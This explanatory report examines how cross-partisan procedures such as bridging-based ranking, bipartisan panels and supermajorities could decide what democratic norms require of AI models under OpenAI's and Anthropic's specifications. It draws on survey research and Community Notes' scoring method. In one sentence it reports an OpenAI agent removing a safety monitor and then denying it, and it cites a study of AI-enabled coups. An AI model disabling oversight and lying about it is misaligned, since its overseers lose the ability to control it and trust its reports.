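# Cross-partisan agreement mechanisms for deciding what democratic norms require of AI

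## What has to be decided, and why not leave it to one body?

Cross-partisan agreement mechanisms are procedures under which a decision stands only if enough members of each opposing political camp accept it. A camp is a group of people who tend to take the same side in political disputes, whether or not they belong to a party. An overall majority is not enough, since one large camp can supply it alone. Four such procedures might help settle what artificial intelligence (AI) systems should do when people ask them for help with politics. Bridging-based ranking scores a text by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree. A review panel divides its seats between rival parties and rules on cases or texts. A supermajority rule requires a set share of votes above one half, such as three fifths or two thirds. Finally, a developer can let several parties help write the rules for its models.

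AI developers already write those rules. A model specification is a developer's written account of how its AI models should behave, and the two best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) reports that in August 2026 no other company published a stand-alone document of this kind for use in training. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September. Developers can use these documents to produce training examples and to grade a model's answers afterwards, so changing one sentence can alter what later models do in a very large number of conversations.

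### Norms and laws

A democratic norm is an unwritten expectation about how people win, use and give up power. It has no legal force, but it binds because people on all sides accept it.

The two-term limit on American presidents was a norm before it was a law. George Washington left office after two terms in 1797, and for more than 140 years no president served a third, though nothing in the Constitution prevented it. Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term in 1940 and won. His opponents could not challenge him in court. They could only tell voters that he was breaking a tradition, and most voters did not mind enough to vote against him. In 1951 the states ratified the Twenty-second Amendment, which put the limit in writing and gave officials and judges a duty to apply it.

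Suppose a campaign worker in 1940 had asked an AI system for help with Roosevelt's third presidential campaign, and the system's developer had told it to respect democratic norms. A Republican would have read the norm on presidential tenure as a limit of eight years. A Democrat could have answered that the norm protects the voters' power to remove a president, which an open election leaves intact. Both readings fit the instruction, so it gives no guidance until somebody supplies a norm interpretation, which is a written statement of what the norm requires of an AI system in a described class of cases.

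There is usually somebody to ask about questions of law and procedure, but no official keeps a list of what democratic norms require. For the 2026 midterms, OpenAI put registration rules, deadlines and polling places into ChatGPT from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local election officials (OpenAI, *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026).

### The wording of the two specifications

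OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and arranged it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises care as including "following relevant social and professional norms", and OpenAI added a default on following relevant social norms. This protects democratic norms only weakly, because users and developers can change most of the Spec's defaults. They cannot change the rules at the level OpenAI calls "root". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary comparing the new text with its predecessor, finds that the root rules now put more emphasis on violations of applicable law. The Spec therefore restricts requests that break the law more firmly than requests that break a norm.

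The closest thing to a rule about elections is among OpenAI's "red-line principles", its commitments for every use of its models. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) committed not to let its models be used for manipulation, persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged a year later. A bot that sends voters to the wrong polling place clearly erodes participation, but it is much less clear whether an electoral map does so when everyone can still vote and one party can hardly lose.

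OpenAI wants the model to approach political questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The model should not infer such a request from what the person seems to want to hear. This rule covers what the model volunteers, but it gives little guidance on what to do when a party official openly asks for partisan work.

Anthropic goes further on power. It says Claude should refuse actions that would "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, singles out the passage with this comparison as the most striking. To help Claude judge whether power is legitimate, Anthropic asks in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) whether people gain it by means widely seen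 as fair, such as winning elections, or by fraud, coercion or getting round constitutional limits. It also asks whether the power stays subject to checks such as courts and a free press, and whether the people seeking it act openly. Anthropic wants Claude to support checks and balances even beyond what the law requires, which makes norms directly relevant. On contested political questions, it wants Claude to give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally keep its own opinions to itself.

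These are better questions than "is it legal?", but each depends on a word the parties dispute. "Widely seen as fair" is a test of acceptance, which is missing when the parties disagree.

Both texts also describe how models are meant to behave. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic has some specialised models that do not fully fit its constitution. Even full agreement on wording would not settle how a model acts on it.

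### Four candidates for arbiter

An arbiter is a single person or body whose reading of a norm is final. Appointing one would be much simpler than getting rival camps to agree, and there are four obvious candidates.

**The developer.** OpenAI and Anthropic already write the text, train on it and take the blame for the results. They can also correct a bad sentence quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions of the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, all before the larger one in October. The documents are public, and critics can identify the writers and argue with them. A company with customers in both camps also has a commercial reason to keep its model from becoming one party's tool.

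The developer lacks public consent. McMullan and Frazier, who argue that free-speech law protects much of what these documents contain, concede that no democratic process has authorized them. They also note, crediting Nathan Darmon and Tom Reed, that no independent outsider rules on disputes about what the texts mean. Critics writing in Lawfare, an online legal magazine, objected to the word "constitution" itself. They argued that a constitution limits rulers to protect the ruled, whereas Anthropic wrote its document primarily for Claude to read. They asked who has the power to confer constitutional authority. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the text hard to amend, but notes that Anthropic leaves open who controls amendments. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* asks for an internationally approved framework,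 anchored in human rights and vetted by communities, but someone would still have to decide how that framework applies to, for example, a county election board.

The consent objection is not very strong for most of a specification, since nobody needs to vote on how Claude formats a list, but it is strong for norms. Norms depend on acceptance, and a company cannot get a hostile camp to accept them just by drafting them well.

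Letting a developer interpret the norms on power also creates a conflict of interest, because the developer would be deciding what limits apply to itself. A handful of organisations, each led by a few people, develop the most advanced AI, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how executives or officials with exclusive access to such systems could use them to seize power. Anthropic's response is to instruct Claude to refuse Anthropic too. This is a serious response, but Anthropic can rewrite the instruction and train the next Claude on the new version. A company can also steer a model without changing its specification by using system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Another Lawfare article notes that these can change rapidly and that some labs keep theirs private.

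OpenAI does not seem to want to make all of these decisions itself. It explained in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it prefers a chain of command, in which the model follows instructions by rank, partly to avoid "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

**The model.** Of the four, only the model is present when the request arrives, and it can take into account details that no drafter foresaw. Developers increasingly rely on this. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* aims for models to use good judgment where their instructions give no explicit answer. A model that can refuse is also a check on its owner. Would-be autocrats have always needed soldiers and clerks to carry out their orders, and some refused. That check would disappear if AI systems replaced these people and never refused.

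The main objection is in the Model Spec itself. A model that "privately decides" what people really want, "or what future society should choose", replaces their judgment with its own. Scale makes this worse because a widely used model can misread a norm everywhere on the same day, while a county clerk's misreading affects one county. The mistakes may also lean one way. McMullan and Frazier cite a Washington Post analysis in which leading models gave neutral or left-leaning answers to political questions, and other research in which such answers influenced users. No one can yet assume that a model will behave well, either. Constantin reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

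On McMullan and Frazier's reading, OpenAI tells its models to always follow the Model Spec, while Anthropic allows for the possibility that Claude will find part of its constitution unethical.

**The government of the day.** An elected government has the consent that a company lacks, because voters chose it and can dismiss it. It can also bind every developer at once instead of leaving each to its own reading of democratic norms. McMullan and Frazier accept that the state must be able to intervene where powerful AI threatens catastrophe.

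But democratic norms exist largely to restrain whoever holds office. A government ruling on whether its own party may redraw districts is judging its own case, and its interpretation might last only until the next election. Governments are tempted to edit a developer's specification because it is written in plain English that a legislator's aide can mark up, and the change affects everything the developer trains afterwards.

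In the United States, the First Amendment is also an obstacle to government control. A law that dictated the political content of a specification would regulate speech by its content, and the Supreme Court treated such rules as presumptively unconstitutional in Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015). In Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. McMullan and Frazier think a forced edit to an AI constitution would fail for similar reasons. They say the government can still require developers to disclose their texts, regulate conduct, and decline to buy models it dislikes, which is how federal rules on "unbiased" AI work. Governments elsewhere may not face the same barrier.

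**The courts.** Judges would supply the independent adjudication that Darmon and Reed find missing. They hear both sides and publish their reasons, and a higher court can correct them. Many keep their posts when the government changes. They also have long experience deciding what vague words require in particular cases. If one body had to do this alone, the courts would probably be the least bad choice.

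Courts are poorly placed to decide what democratic norms require, because norms cover conduct that the law leaves open. In Rucho v. Common Cause (2019), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot decide whether an electoral map favours one party too much, because they have no legal standard to measure it by. A judge who enforced norms would be turning them into law without a vote. Federal courts also rule only on live disputes between parties, often months after the event, while an AI agent may finish a task the same afternoon it is assigned. Supreme Court justices also have a direct stake in questions about the size of their own court.

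### Three test cases

This report uses three requests to test the procedures. The disputes behind them come from American politics, but the AI's role is hypothetical. In each case, an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, does work that party staff and lawyers have done until now.

**New districts between censuses.** A legislative aide asks the agent to redraw a state's congressional districts in the middle of the decade, so that the aide's party wins as many seats as the law allows. Both parties redrew districts for this purpose in 2025. Texas Republicans, urged on by President Trump, passed a map meant to gain up to five seats. California Democrats responded with a map meant to gain up to five seats for their party, and the state's voters approved it that November. States must redraw their districts after the census every ten years. Federal law does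 not forbid them to redraw again sooner, but some states' laws do. The test case assumes a state without such a law.

One can read the norm as "once a decade, whatever the other side does" or as a truce that ends when the other side breaks it. One can also hold that a popular vote makes a breach acceptable. Anthropic's questions do not settle which view is right. The legislature acts openly and by a lawful vote, and the dispute is about whether the politicians who benefit will still have to answer to voters.

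**More seats on a supreme court.** A senator's office asks the agent to draft a bill that adds four seats to the US Supreme Court, and then write the speeches, articles and messages that promote it. The Constitution leaves the number of justices to Congress, which has kept it at nine since 1869. Roosevelt tried to add up to six in 1937 and failed, with many in his own party against him. Democrats in Congress proposed four new seats in 2021, and Republicans condemned the plan as court-packing. Yet in 2016 the Republican governors of Arizona and Georgia each signed a law adding two seats to their state's supreme court.

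Opponents say that adding seats for political advantage destroys a court's independence. Supporters of the 2021 bill replied that Republicans had already broken the norms on appointments and that Congress was using a power it clearly has. An AI might also reasonably treat the two parts of the request differently, because drafting is close to clerical work, whereas promotion uses the model's persuasive ability to help one side.

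**Delay in certifying a county's vote.** Certification is the formal act by which local officials confirm a count. In this test case, a member of a county election board alleges irregularities some days before the certification deadline and asks the agent to prepare a motion to postpone the vote on certification, a demand for records and a public statement. Courts have enforced the deadlines that state laws set for certifying. When two Republican supervisors in Cochise County, Arizona, let the deadline pass in November 2022, a judge ordered the board to certify. Such rulings don't settle whether a board may spend the days before the deadline investigating, and in this test case state law has no provision on it.

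Democrats have mostly argued that complaints should go to court after certification, and that prompt certification is part of how a losing side accepts defeat. Many Republicans answer that officials should not certify a count they have reason to doubt. The right answer may well depend on how strong the evidence of irregularities is, which the agent will often be unable to check.

### Capture, deadlock and default

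Capture happens when one party, company, government or organised group controls a procedure's results, against the procedure's purpose. A developer that picks every member of a panel, or a party that sends its activists to pose as neutral raters, may get the results it wants without bribery, threats or any breach of the published rules.

A procedure deadlocks when it produces no decision because the required agreement is missing. A single arbiter rarely deadlocks, which is much of its appeal. Any rule that gives each camp a say also gives each some power to block decisions, and a camp that prefers the status quo may use that power.

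The default is what applies, or what the AI does, when there is no decision. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI told its models to "default to inaction" when two root-level principles conflict. Even this cautious-sounding default favours one side in the test cases. If the agent will not draw the map, the old districts have a better chance of surviving. If it will not prepare the papers to delay certification, the county is more likely to certify on time, which is what one camp wanted.

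## How far do rival partisans agree about democratic norms, and what does agreement prove?

A procedure that needs both camps' consent is useful only if the camps already agree about something or could come to agree. Political scientists have looked for such agreement among Americans for more than sixty years, and have mostly found that people share general principles but disagree about how they apply to particular cases. This is a problem for anyone drafting norm interpretations, because those interpretations are about particular cases.

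### Shared principles, disputed cases

*Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (Prothro and Grigg, 1960), an early and famous study, surveyed registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Well over nine in ten agreed that democracy is the best form of government and that a minority should be free to criticise majority decisions. But the same voters reached no consensus on ten concrete statements that applied such principles. For example, fewer than half would have let a legally elected Communist take office as mayor.

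Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who have surveyed academics and the public about American democracy since 2017, found a modern version of this gap. In a survey for its report *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026), people rated three invented countries from 0 to 100. One was a strong democracy, one had regular elections but only partly independent courts, and one had no real electoral competition. Democrats and Republicans put the three in the same order but disagreed about their own country. In February and March 2026, Republicans gave the United States 64 and Democrats 45, the largest partisan difference the group had measured.

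Some specific norms have support on both sides. After a gunman killed the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk in September 2025, 95% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats disapproved of the killing, according to Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America* (2025). Only 16% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats wanted their party to redraw districts for advantage even where that might be illegal. Support for press freedom was much weaker. Half of Democrats said their party should use the federal broadcasting regulator to heavily restrict or shut down Fox News, and 47% of Republicans said the same about MSNBC.

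Support for "constitutional hardball" also fell in both parties between 2019 and July 2026, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). Scholars use the term for moves that the formal rules allow but that break with established norms. Among Republicans, the shares who thought it appropriate to add seats to the Supreme Court (the second test case) and to use the Justice Department to investigate political opponents each fell by at least ten percentage points.

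Republicans and Democrats disagree most sharply about whether American elections meet standards that both parties profess. In July 2026, 80% of Republicans but only 56% of Democrats said that all adult citizens have an equal opportunity to vote, while 62% of Democrats but only 25% of Republicans said that elections are free of pervasive fraud or manipulation. This matters for the county board in the third test case, because both parties could accept that officials should certify an honest count on time and still disagree about nearly every count that a losing candidate disputes.

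Similar survey totals can hide disagreement. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 55% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected the midterms to be fair and accurate. In August 2022 the figures had been 46% and 81%. The gap had almost closed, mostly because Democrats had lost confidence, but the two parties still worried about different things. If both camps approved an interpretation telling an AI to "protect fair elections", one might have fraud in mind and the other voter suppression, and the vote would look like agreement until the AI received a hard request.

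Confidence in the vote count also changes with the expected result. Between early 2026 and July, the share of Republicans who trusted the national vote count fell from 70% to 58%, while the Democratic share rose from 55% to 66%. Bright Line Watch suggests that one reason was the growing likelihood of a Democratic win in Congress. An interpretation that both parties approve in March may no longer have both parties' support in October.

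### What people will give up for a norm

Survey respondents can endorse a democratic norm without giving anything up. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested whether voters would uphold such norms when doing so could mean rejecting a candidate they otherwise preferred. They showed a national sample pairs of invented candidates and asked which one each person would vote for. They randomly assigned the candidates' parties, policies and other traits, and gave some candidates a position that violates a democratic principle, such as support for a redistricting plan that would give their party extra seats despite a decline in the polls. Because these positions were also assigned at random, the resulting loss of votes measures the effect of the violation.

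A small model guided the design. Suppose there is one policy issue, and x is the point on it that a voter likes best. The voter's satisfaction with a candidate who stands at c is:

−α(x − c)² − δM

Here α is how much the voter cares about policy and δ is how much the voter cares about democracy. M is 1 if the candidate has taken an undemocratic position and 0 if not. When neither candidate has taken one, voters divide at the midpoint between the two. When one candidate has, the dividing line moves towards that candidate by δ/(2αD), where D is the distance between the candidates, and the voters it passes switch to the other candidate. If α = 1 and δ = 2, the line moves half a point when the candidates are at 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, and a sixth of a point when they are at 2 and 8. Voters care about democracy equally in both cases, but the same violation loses the candidate far less support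 in the second because the alternative is further away.

In experimental match-ups, candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7% of their vote share on average, but only 3.5% in match-ups resembling real elections. About 13.1% of respondents punished a violation when doing so meant voting against their own party. Supporters of both parties judged the other side's violations more harshly than their own side's, and the gap was about the same for each party. Voters punished extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes more than they punished violations of democratic principles.

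Graham and Svolik checked this against a real election. The day before Montana's 2017 special election for Congress, one candidate assaulted a journalist. The news came too late to affect votes already cast by post, so Graham and Svolik compared those with election-day votes in each precinct. They found that voters crossed party lines to punish the assault only in moderate precincts.

These results do not apply directly to AI. A voter who rejects an undemocratic candidate may also give up a policy they want, such as a tax cut. Someone who approves one sentence about how an AI should handle a request to delay election certification gives up much less, so ordinary citizens may be more principled about a model specification than about a ballot. This reasoning does not extend to party officials, who would know quite well which seats they could lose because of a sentence about redistricting.

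In Graham and Svolik's model, voters recognise a violation and tolerate it. Krishnarajan (2022), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, argues that many people don't see a violation at all when they like its purpose. In late 2020, he gave 3,331 Americans short descriptions of an unnamed senator's actions. Each description had left-wing and right-wing versions, each with a regular and an undemocratic form. In the regular form of one description, the senator hosts a dinner for a group that campaigns on immigration. In the undemocratic form, the senator also trades political influence for the group's money. Respondents rated on a five-point scale whether the behaviour made the country more or less democratic.

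Among right-wing respondents, 48% said that regular left-wing behaviour made the country "much less democratic", and 46% of left-wing respondents said the same of regular right-wing behaviour. When the behaviour was undemocratic, 62% of left-wing respondents called it highly undemocratic if its aim was right-wing, but only 36% did if its aim was left-wing. Among right-wing respondents, 51% called it highly undemocratic if its aim was left-wing, but only 27% did if its aim was right-wing. Krishnarajan estimates that 66% of all respondents rated undemocratic behaviour they agreed with as at least as democratic as regular behaviour they disagreed with. He found the same pattern in surveys of more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies, though it was weaker in old, well-functioning ones.

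The bias remained when Krishnarajan tried to rule out that respondents were just venting or that they define democracy differently from political scientists. He first asked whether people approved of the behaviour, so that they could express their annoyance before judging how democratic it was. He also had each person choose the feature of democracy they valued most and judge the behaviour by that. The bias was larger for blatant violations, such as a ban on protest by one side, than for small ones, so choosing clearer examples would not remove it.

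If he is right, asking raters or panel members "does this request violate democratic norms?" will often measure whether they like the request's purpose. Removing party names wouldn't be enough, since his senator had no party. Describing only the procedural step, and not the policy, might help. That is feasible for certification, where raters can be told that a board wants more time without being told who lost. It is harder with a bill that adds Supreme Court seats, because everyone knows which party controls the Senate.

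### Mistaken beliefs about the other camp

Some of this disagreement comes from misjudging opponents. *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (Braley and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 2,000 American partisans and found that the people most willing to break democratic norms were those who thought the other party would break them. Partisans on both sides overestimated their opponents' willingness to do so. Polarised media and conspicuous norm-breaking by politicians probably contribute to this error.

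The same team then ran two experiments with about 4,400 people in all. They had partisans guess how the other party's supporters had answered questions about undemocratic acts, then showed them the real answers. Those who saw the real answers became more committed to democratic norms and less willing to vote for candidates who break them. Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tested 25 short treatments on 32,059 Americans, and correcting this kind of misperception was among the most effective at reducing support for undemocratic practices. These are survey answers, not behaviour in a close election, but unlike many such treatments, this one has held up in a large comparison.

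A developer could easily use this by publishing what each camp thinks of a proposed interpretation before anyone votes on it. But a correction only works when people are wrong about the other party. By late 2025, Democrats and Republicans who expected the other party to redraw districts mid-decade were right.

### Redistricting between censuses

In September 2025, Bright Line Watch asked people what they thought of redistricting to benefit one party outside the normal ten-year cycle. It randomly varied which party redistricted first and sometimes left the parties unnamed. In July 2026 it repeated the question with the party unnamed. Nobody has polled the public on whether an AI agent should draw such a map.

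| Who redraws districts, and when the question was asked | Republicans who approve | Democrats who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, moving first (September 2025) | 64% | 8% |
| Democrats, responding in another state (September 2025) | 40% | 62% |
| Democrats, moving first (September 2025) | 33% | 34% |
| An unnamed party, moving first (September 2025) | 52% | 13% |
| An unnamed party, responding (September 2025) | 47% | 61% |
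| An unnamed party, outside the normal cycle (July 2026) | 34% | 11% |

An interpretation of democratic norms might say that the agent should not help a party redraw districts for its own advantage between censuses. In July 2026, that interpretation would have had a fair chance of winning support in both parties, since only about a third of Republicans and a ninth of Democrats approved of the practice. Ten months earlier, it would probably have failed among Republicans.

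Partisans disagree about the exception for retaliation. Most Democrats approved of redrawing in response to the other side, whether or not the question named the parties. Republicans were split on an unnamed party's response and mostly did not approve of a Democratic one. Retaliation is now the usual case. Since Texas acted, so many states have redrawn their districts or seriously debated doing so that almost any legislative aide can describe a new map as a response. On this evidence, partisans might agree about redrawing first, which hardly anyone now admits to doing, but they disagree about redrawing in response, which is what an AI agent would actually be asked to do.

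A voter who dislikes a map and thinks the legislature is behaving badly might still think software should give competent help with a lawful request to draw it. The survey figures therefore set an upper limit on what one can infer about a refusal. Separate experiments are needed to measure approval of actual AI answers.

Bright Line Watch found that in states where Republicans had attempted to redraw the map, 33% of Democrats thought their state's districts were fair, against 80% in states where Democrats had made the attempt. For Republicans, the figures were 48% where Democrats had made the attempt and 86% where their own party had. But it generally found no such difference in whether people approved of mid-decade redistricting as a practice. The comparison is rough because states differ in many other ways, but people's views of the practice seem to depend less on which party acted in their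 state than their views of the map do. This is a reason to ask the camps to agree in advance on rules for a class of cases, as a norm interpretation does, rather than asking them about each request as it comes in.

Expert opinion can inform disputes that the public can't settle, but it can't replace the consent of both camps. In September 2025, 92% of the political scientists surveyed called the Texas map a threat to democracy, but 69% of Republicans in the public sample approved of it. The experts split over California's reply, with 38% calling it a threat and 32% a benefit. To protect its experts' anonymity, Bright Line Watch collects no demographic data on them, so nobody can check whether the Republicans among them agree with the rest.

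### A consensus or a truce?

In most fields, agreement between both camps on an interpretation would prove little about whether it is correct. Democratic norms are unusual because they bind by shared acceptance, so if both camps accept that districts stay fixed for ten years, the norm has most of what it needs to exist. Acceptance also gives the losing side a reason to comply. A developer whose model refuses to draw a map can tell the disappointed aide that members of the aide's own party accepted the rule.

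How much respect an agreement deserves depends on why people agreed. The philosopher John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), described an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religious and moral outlooks support the same political principles, each for reasons found in their own outlook. He contrasted it with a modus vivendi, or truce, which each side keeps because it cannot win outright. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler should uphold the true religion, and where they tolerated each other, they did so only while neither could prevail. We can tell the two kinds of agreement apart when one side gains power, because a truce tends to end then, whereas people who hold a principle for its own sake keep to it.

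By that test, much of Americans' agreement about norms looks like a truce. Bright Line Watch asked partisans whether one party may break democratic norms after the other has done so. When their own party had broken them first, 67% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats said the other side may never respond in kind. When the other party had broken them first, 52% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats said their own side may respond in kind at least sometimes.

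The reversal is plainly self-serving, but the idea that a norm is conditional need not be. Many people sincerely believe in keeping contracts and also believe that a contract lapses when the other party breaks it. When experts were asked a version of the question that named no party, seven in ten said that violating a norm in response to a violation is sometimes acceptable to restore balance. An interpretation could include that condition openly, but it would then need to specify who decides that the other side broke the norm first, which is most of the argument in the redistricting dispute.

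Rawls would not have accepted a poll as proof of legitimacy. He warned against a view of justice that is "political in the wrong way", built by striking a balance among existing opinions. In his account, the principles must first be justified independently, and he asks only afterwards whether people with different outlooks could support them. He was also writing about the basic structure of a constitution, not administrative details such as a county election board's deadlines.

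He did allow that a truce can become something better as people who live under fair rules come to value them. For an AI developer, a truce may be good enough to start with. It should probably have an expiry date, so that the camps have to renew it and the developer finds out when one of them is no longer committed to it.

### When the parties agree against everyone else

A harder objection is that rival parties can sincerely and stably agree on something bad for everybody else. Richard Katz and Peter Mair argued in 1995 that established parties in Western Europe had come to behave like a cartel. They relied on public subsidies and wrote the rules for receiving them, which protected all the established parties from the consequences of losing and put new parties at a disadvantage. They still competed, but within limits that suited them all.

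In the United States, for example, the chairmen of the Republican and Democratic parties founded the commission in 1987 that ran the presidential debates for decades. From 2000 it admitted only candidates who averaged at least 15% in national polls, and no minor-party candidate qualified under that rule. After the 2000 census, California's two main parties agreed on maps that kept their incumbents safe. None of the state's 153 congressional and legislative seats up for election in 2004 changed party.

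The courts have tolerated such bargains. After the 1970 census, Connecticut drew state legislative districts so that each party's share of the seats would roughly match its share of the statewide vote. The Supreme Court upheld the plan in Gaffney v. Cummings (1973), and saw little reason to interfere when a state tries to divide power fairly between the parties. Connecticut's plan is easier to defend than California's, because giving parties seats in proportion to their votes is a recognisable idea of fairness. But this is fairness between two parties, and such a deal can leave a voter in a safe district with no real contest and offers nothing to a supporter of a third party.

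Agreement can also result from a threat. Ohio's bipartisan commission approved a new congressional map unanimously in 2025, which is why Bright Line Watch does not count it as either party's attempt. The map made two districts held by Democrats harder for them to keep. The commission's Democrats voted for it because the Republican legislature could otherwise have passed something worse, a reason that can't be seen from the vote alone.

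The same thing could happen in a model specification. Both parties might agree that an AI should help major-party candidates with ballot paperwork but treat a minor party's petition drive as a likely source of fraud. They might also agree that it should not draft ballot measures on term limits because these "undermine stable institutions". Either interpretation could easily pass a cross-partisan vote, but the vote would not be evidence in its favour.

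None of the several replies to this objection fully answers it. Herbert Kitschelt, a critic of the cartel thesis, argued in 2000 that collusion is unstable because each party can gain votes by defecting. Green and radical-right parties did win seats in many European parliaments. This is less reassuring in the United States, where winner-take-all elections already keep most new parties out.

Another reply is to ask each camp's voters instead of its officials. Voters have no seat to protect, and they sometimes disagree with their leaders. By July 2026, for example, most Republicans did not approve of mid-decade redistricting, although Republican legislators had started the current round. A random sample of each party's supporters would be much less likely than its negotiators to accept a bargain that serves the negotiators' own interests.

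Procedures can also include citizens who belong to no party. Gallup counted a record 45% of American adults as independents in 2025. Graham and Svolik provide some evidence that including them would help. They found that only independents and people who merely lean towards a party backed the more democratic candidate often enough to defeat an undemocratic one from either side. California's voters took redistricting away from the legislature and gave it to a commission of five Democrats, five Republicans and four people from neither party. A map needs at least three votes from each group to pass.

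Most independents, though, lean towards one party and usually vote for it, so they are not a neutral public. This is why Pew and Bright Line Watch count leaners as partisans. An activist can also drop a party registration to qualify as an independent. Giving a third group its own veto makes deadlock more likely, and a party that rejects the norm itself can still use its veto to block it. Ordinary voters can also choose hardball, as Californians did in 2025 when they set aside their own commission's map.

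It therefore makes sense to ask who bears the burden of any agreed interpretation and whether those people had a say. If the two parties mainly restrain themselves, as when they promise not to redraw districts early, their agreement is good evidence that the rule is fair, because each gives up something it wants. But a cartel would also agree to rules that mainly restrain minor parties, challengers or voters, so those rules need a justification other than the two parties' agreement.

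## How does bridging-based ranking find agreement between opposing camps?

If a developer used bridging-based ranking on interpretations of democratic norms, people on all sides would rate the proposals, and a formula would pick out those supported by people who usually disagree. No arbiter would have to read the proposals, but someone would still have to design the formula and decide what counts as a divide and how much support is enough.

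Aviv Ovadya, who studies technology governance, made the case for this kind of ranking in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a 2022 policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center. He criticised social media feeds that rank posts by engagement, meaning clicks, replies and shares. Attention can bring money and power, so these feeds influence which politicians and journalists succeed, and he argued that they favour the divisive ones. A feed could instead promote posts that get positive reactions from diverse audiences. Ovadya wanted the affected public to decide what feeds promote, with bridging as the default. In 2023, he and Luke Thorburn extended the idea to public consultation and governance.

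Bridging-based ranking was in use before it had that name. Before Australia's 2013 election, a website called YourView gave commenters a credibility rating that rose when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments. Polis, an open-source consultation tool that informed Taiwan's policy on ridesharing, ranks comments by how much approval they get across groups of like-minded participants.

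The best-known use of bridging-based ranking is Community Notes on X, which began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Users write short notes that correct posts or add context, other users rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which ones everybody sees. At first a note needed "helpful" ratings from 84% of its raters, so one large camp could meet the threshold alone. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) dates the switch to bridging to 28 February 2022. Meta has since replaced outside fact-checkers with its own notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes* explains that the company does not think it should be among "the arbiters of truth".

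### The model behind Community Notes

X shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. The algorithm works out those points of view from the ratings alone, using a method that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues developed at Twitter and described in *Birdwatch* (2022).

Picture a table with a row for every rater and a column for every note. A "helpful" rating goes in as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, but most cells stay empty because nobody rates more than a sliver of the notes. Matrix factorisation, a standard technique for recommending films or products, gives each rater and each note a few numbers that together reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible. The formula is:

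predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is the leniency of one rater, u. The rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, and the note's slant, fₙ, are positions on the same line, with zero in the middle. Their product raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, iₙ, is the approval that the other terms don't explain. Community Notes uses only iₙ as the note's score, whereas a film service would use the viewpoint term to show people what they already like.

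The program places people close together on the line if they rate the same notes the same way, and far apart if they rate them differently. It does this without being told which raters are Democrats.

The program chooses numbers that keep prediction errors small, but it also penalizes large numbers. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept and only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint or slant, so the program attributes approval to viewpoint wherever it can. Suppose that only raters at +1 have rated a note, that they all called it helpful, and that μ is 0.1 and their leniency is zero. Any intercept and slant that add up to the remaining 0.9 fit the ratings equally well, and the penalty is smallest with an intercept of 0.15 and a slant of 0.75. The note would not be shown, because that requires an intercept of 0.40. With equal penalties, the program would split the 0.9 evenly,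 and the note would be shown with an intercept of 0.45.

If raters at −1 also call the note helpful, the intercept has to rise, because a slant raises the prediction for one camp only by lowering it for the other. Wojcik and colleagues chose the unequal penalties because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one.

Scoring takes two rounds. The program first drops notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, then fits the model and labels the notes provisionally. It labels a note "helpful" if its intercept is at least 0.40, "not helpful" if it is −0.08 or lower, and "needs more ratings" otherwise. Next, the program compares each rater's early ratings with these labels and removes raters who matched them less than 66% of the time. The 2022 version also removed people who had written too many poor notes, and the filters together removed roughly half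 the raters. The program then fits the model again to the remaining ratings and issues the final labels.

The filter is meant to keep out careless and malicious raters, but it can also remove someone who sincerely rejects most compromises. Removing such people matters more for norms than for notes, because the procedure is supposed to obtain each camp's consent, and hardliners are part of their camp.

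*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) still gives 0.40 as the threshold for public display, but notes must now also pass other tests. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists a limit on slant (within 0.5 of zero), a minimum surplus of helpful ratings, and filters based on the reasons raters give. X also runs separate versions of the model for some topics and for groups of raters defined by region, country or language.

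### A worked example

Let μ be 0.1 and every rater's leniency zero. Four fifths of the raters sit at +1 and one fifth at −1.

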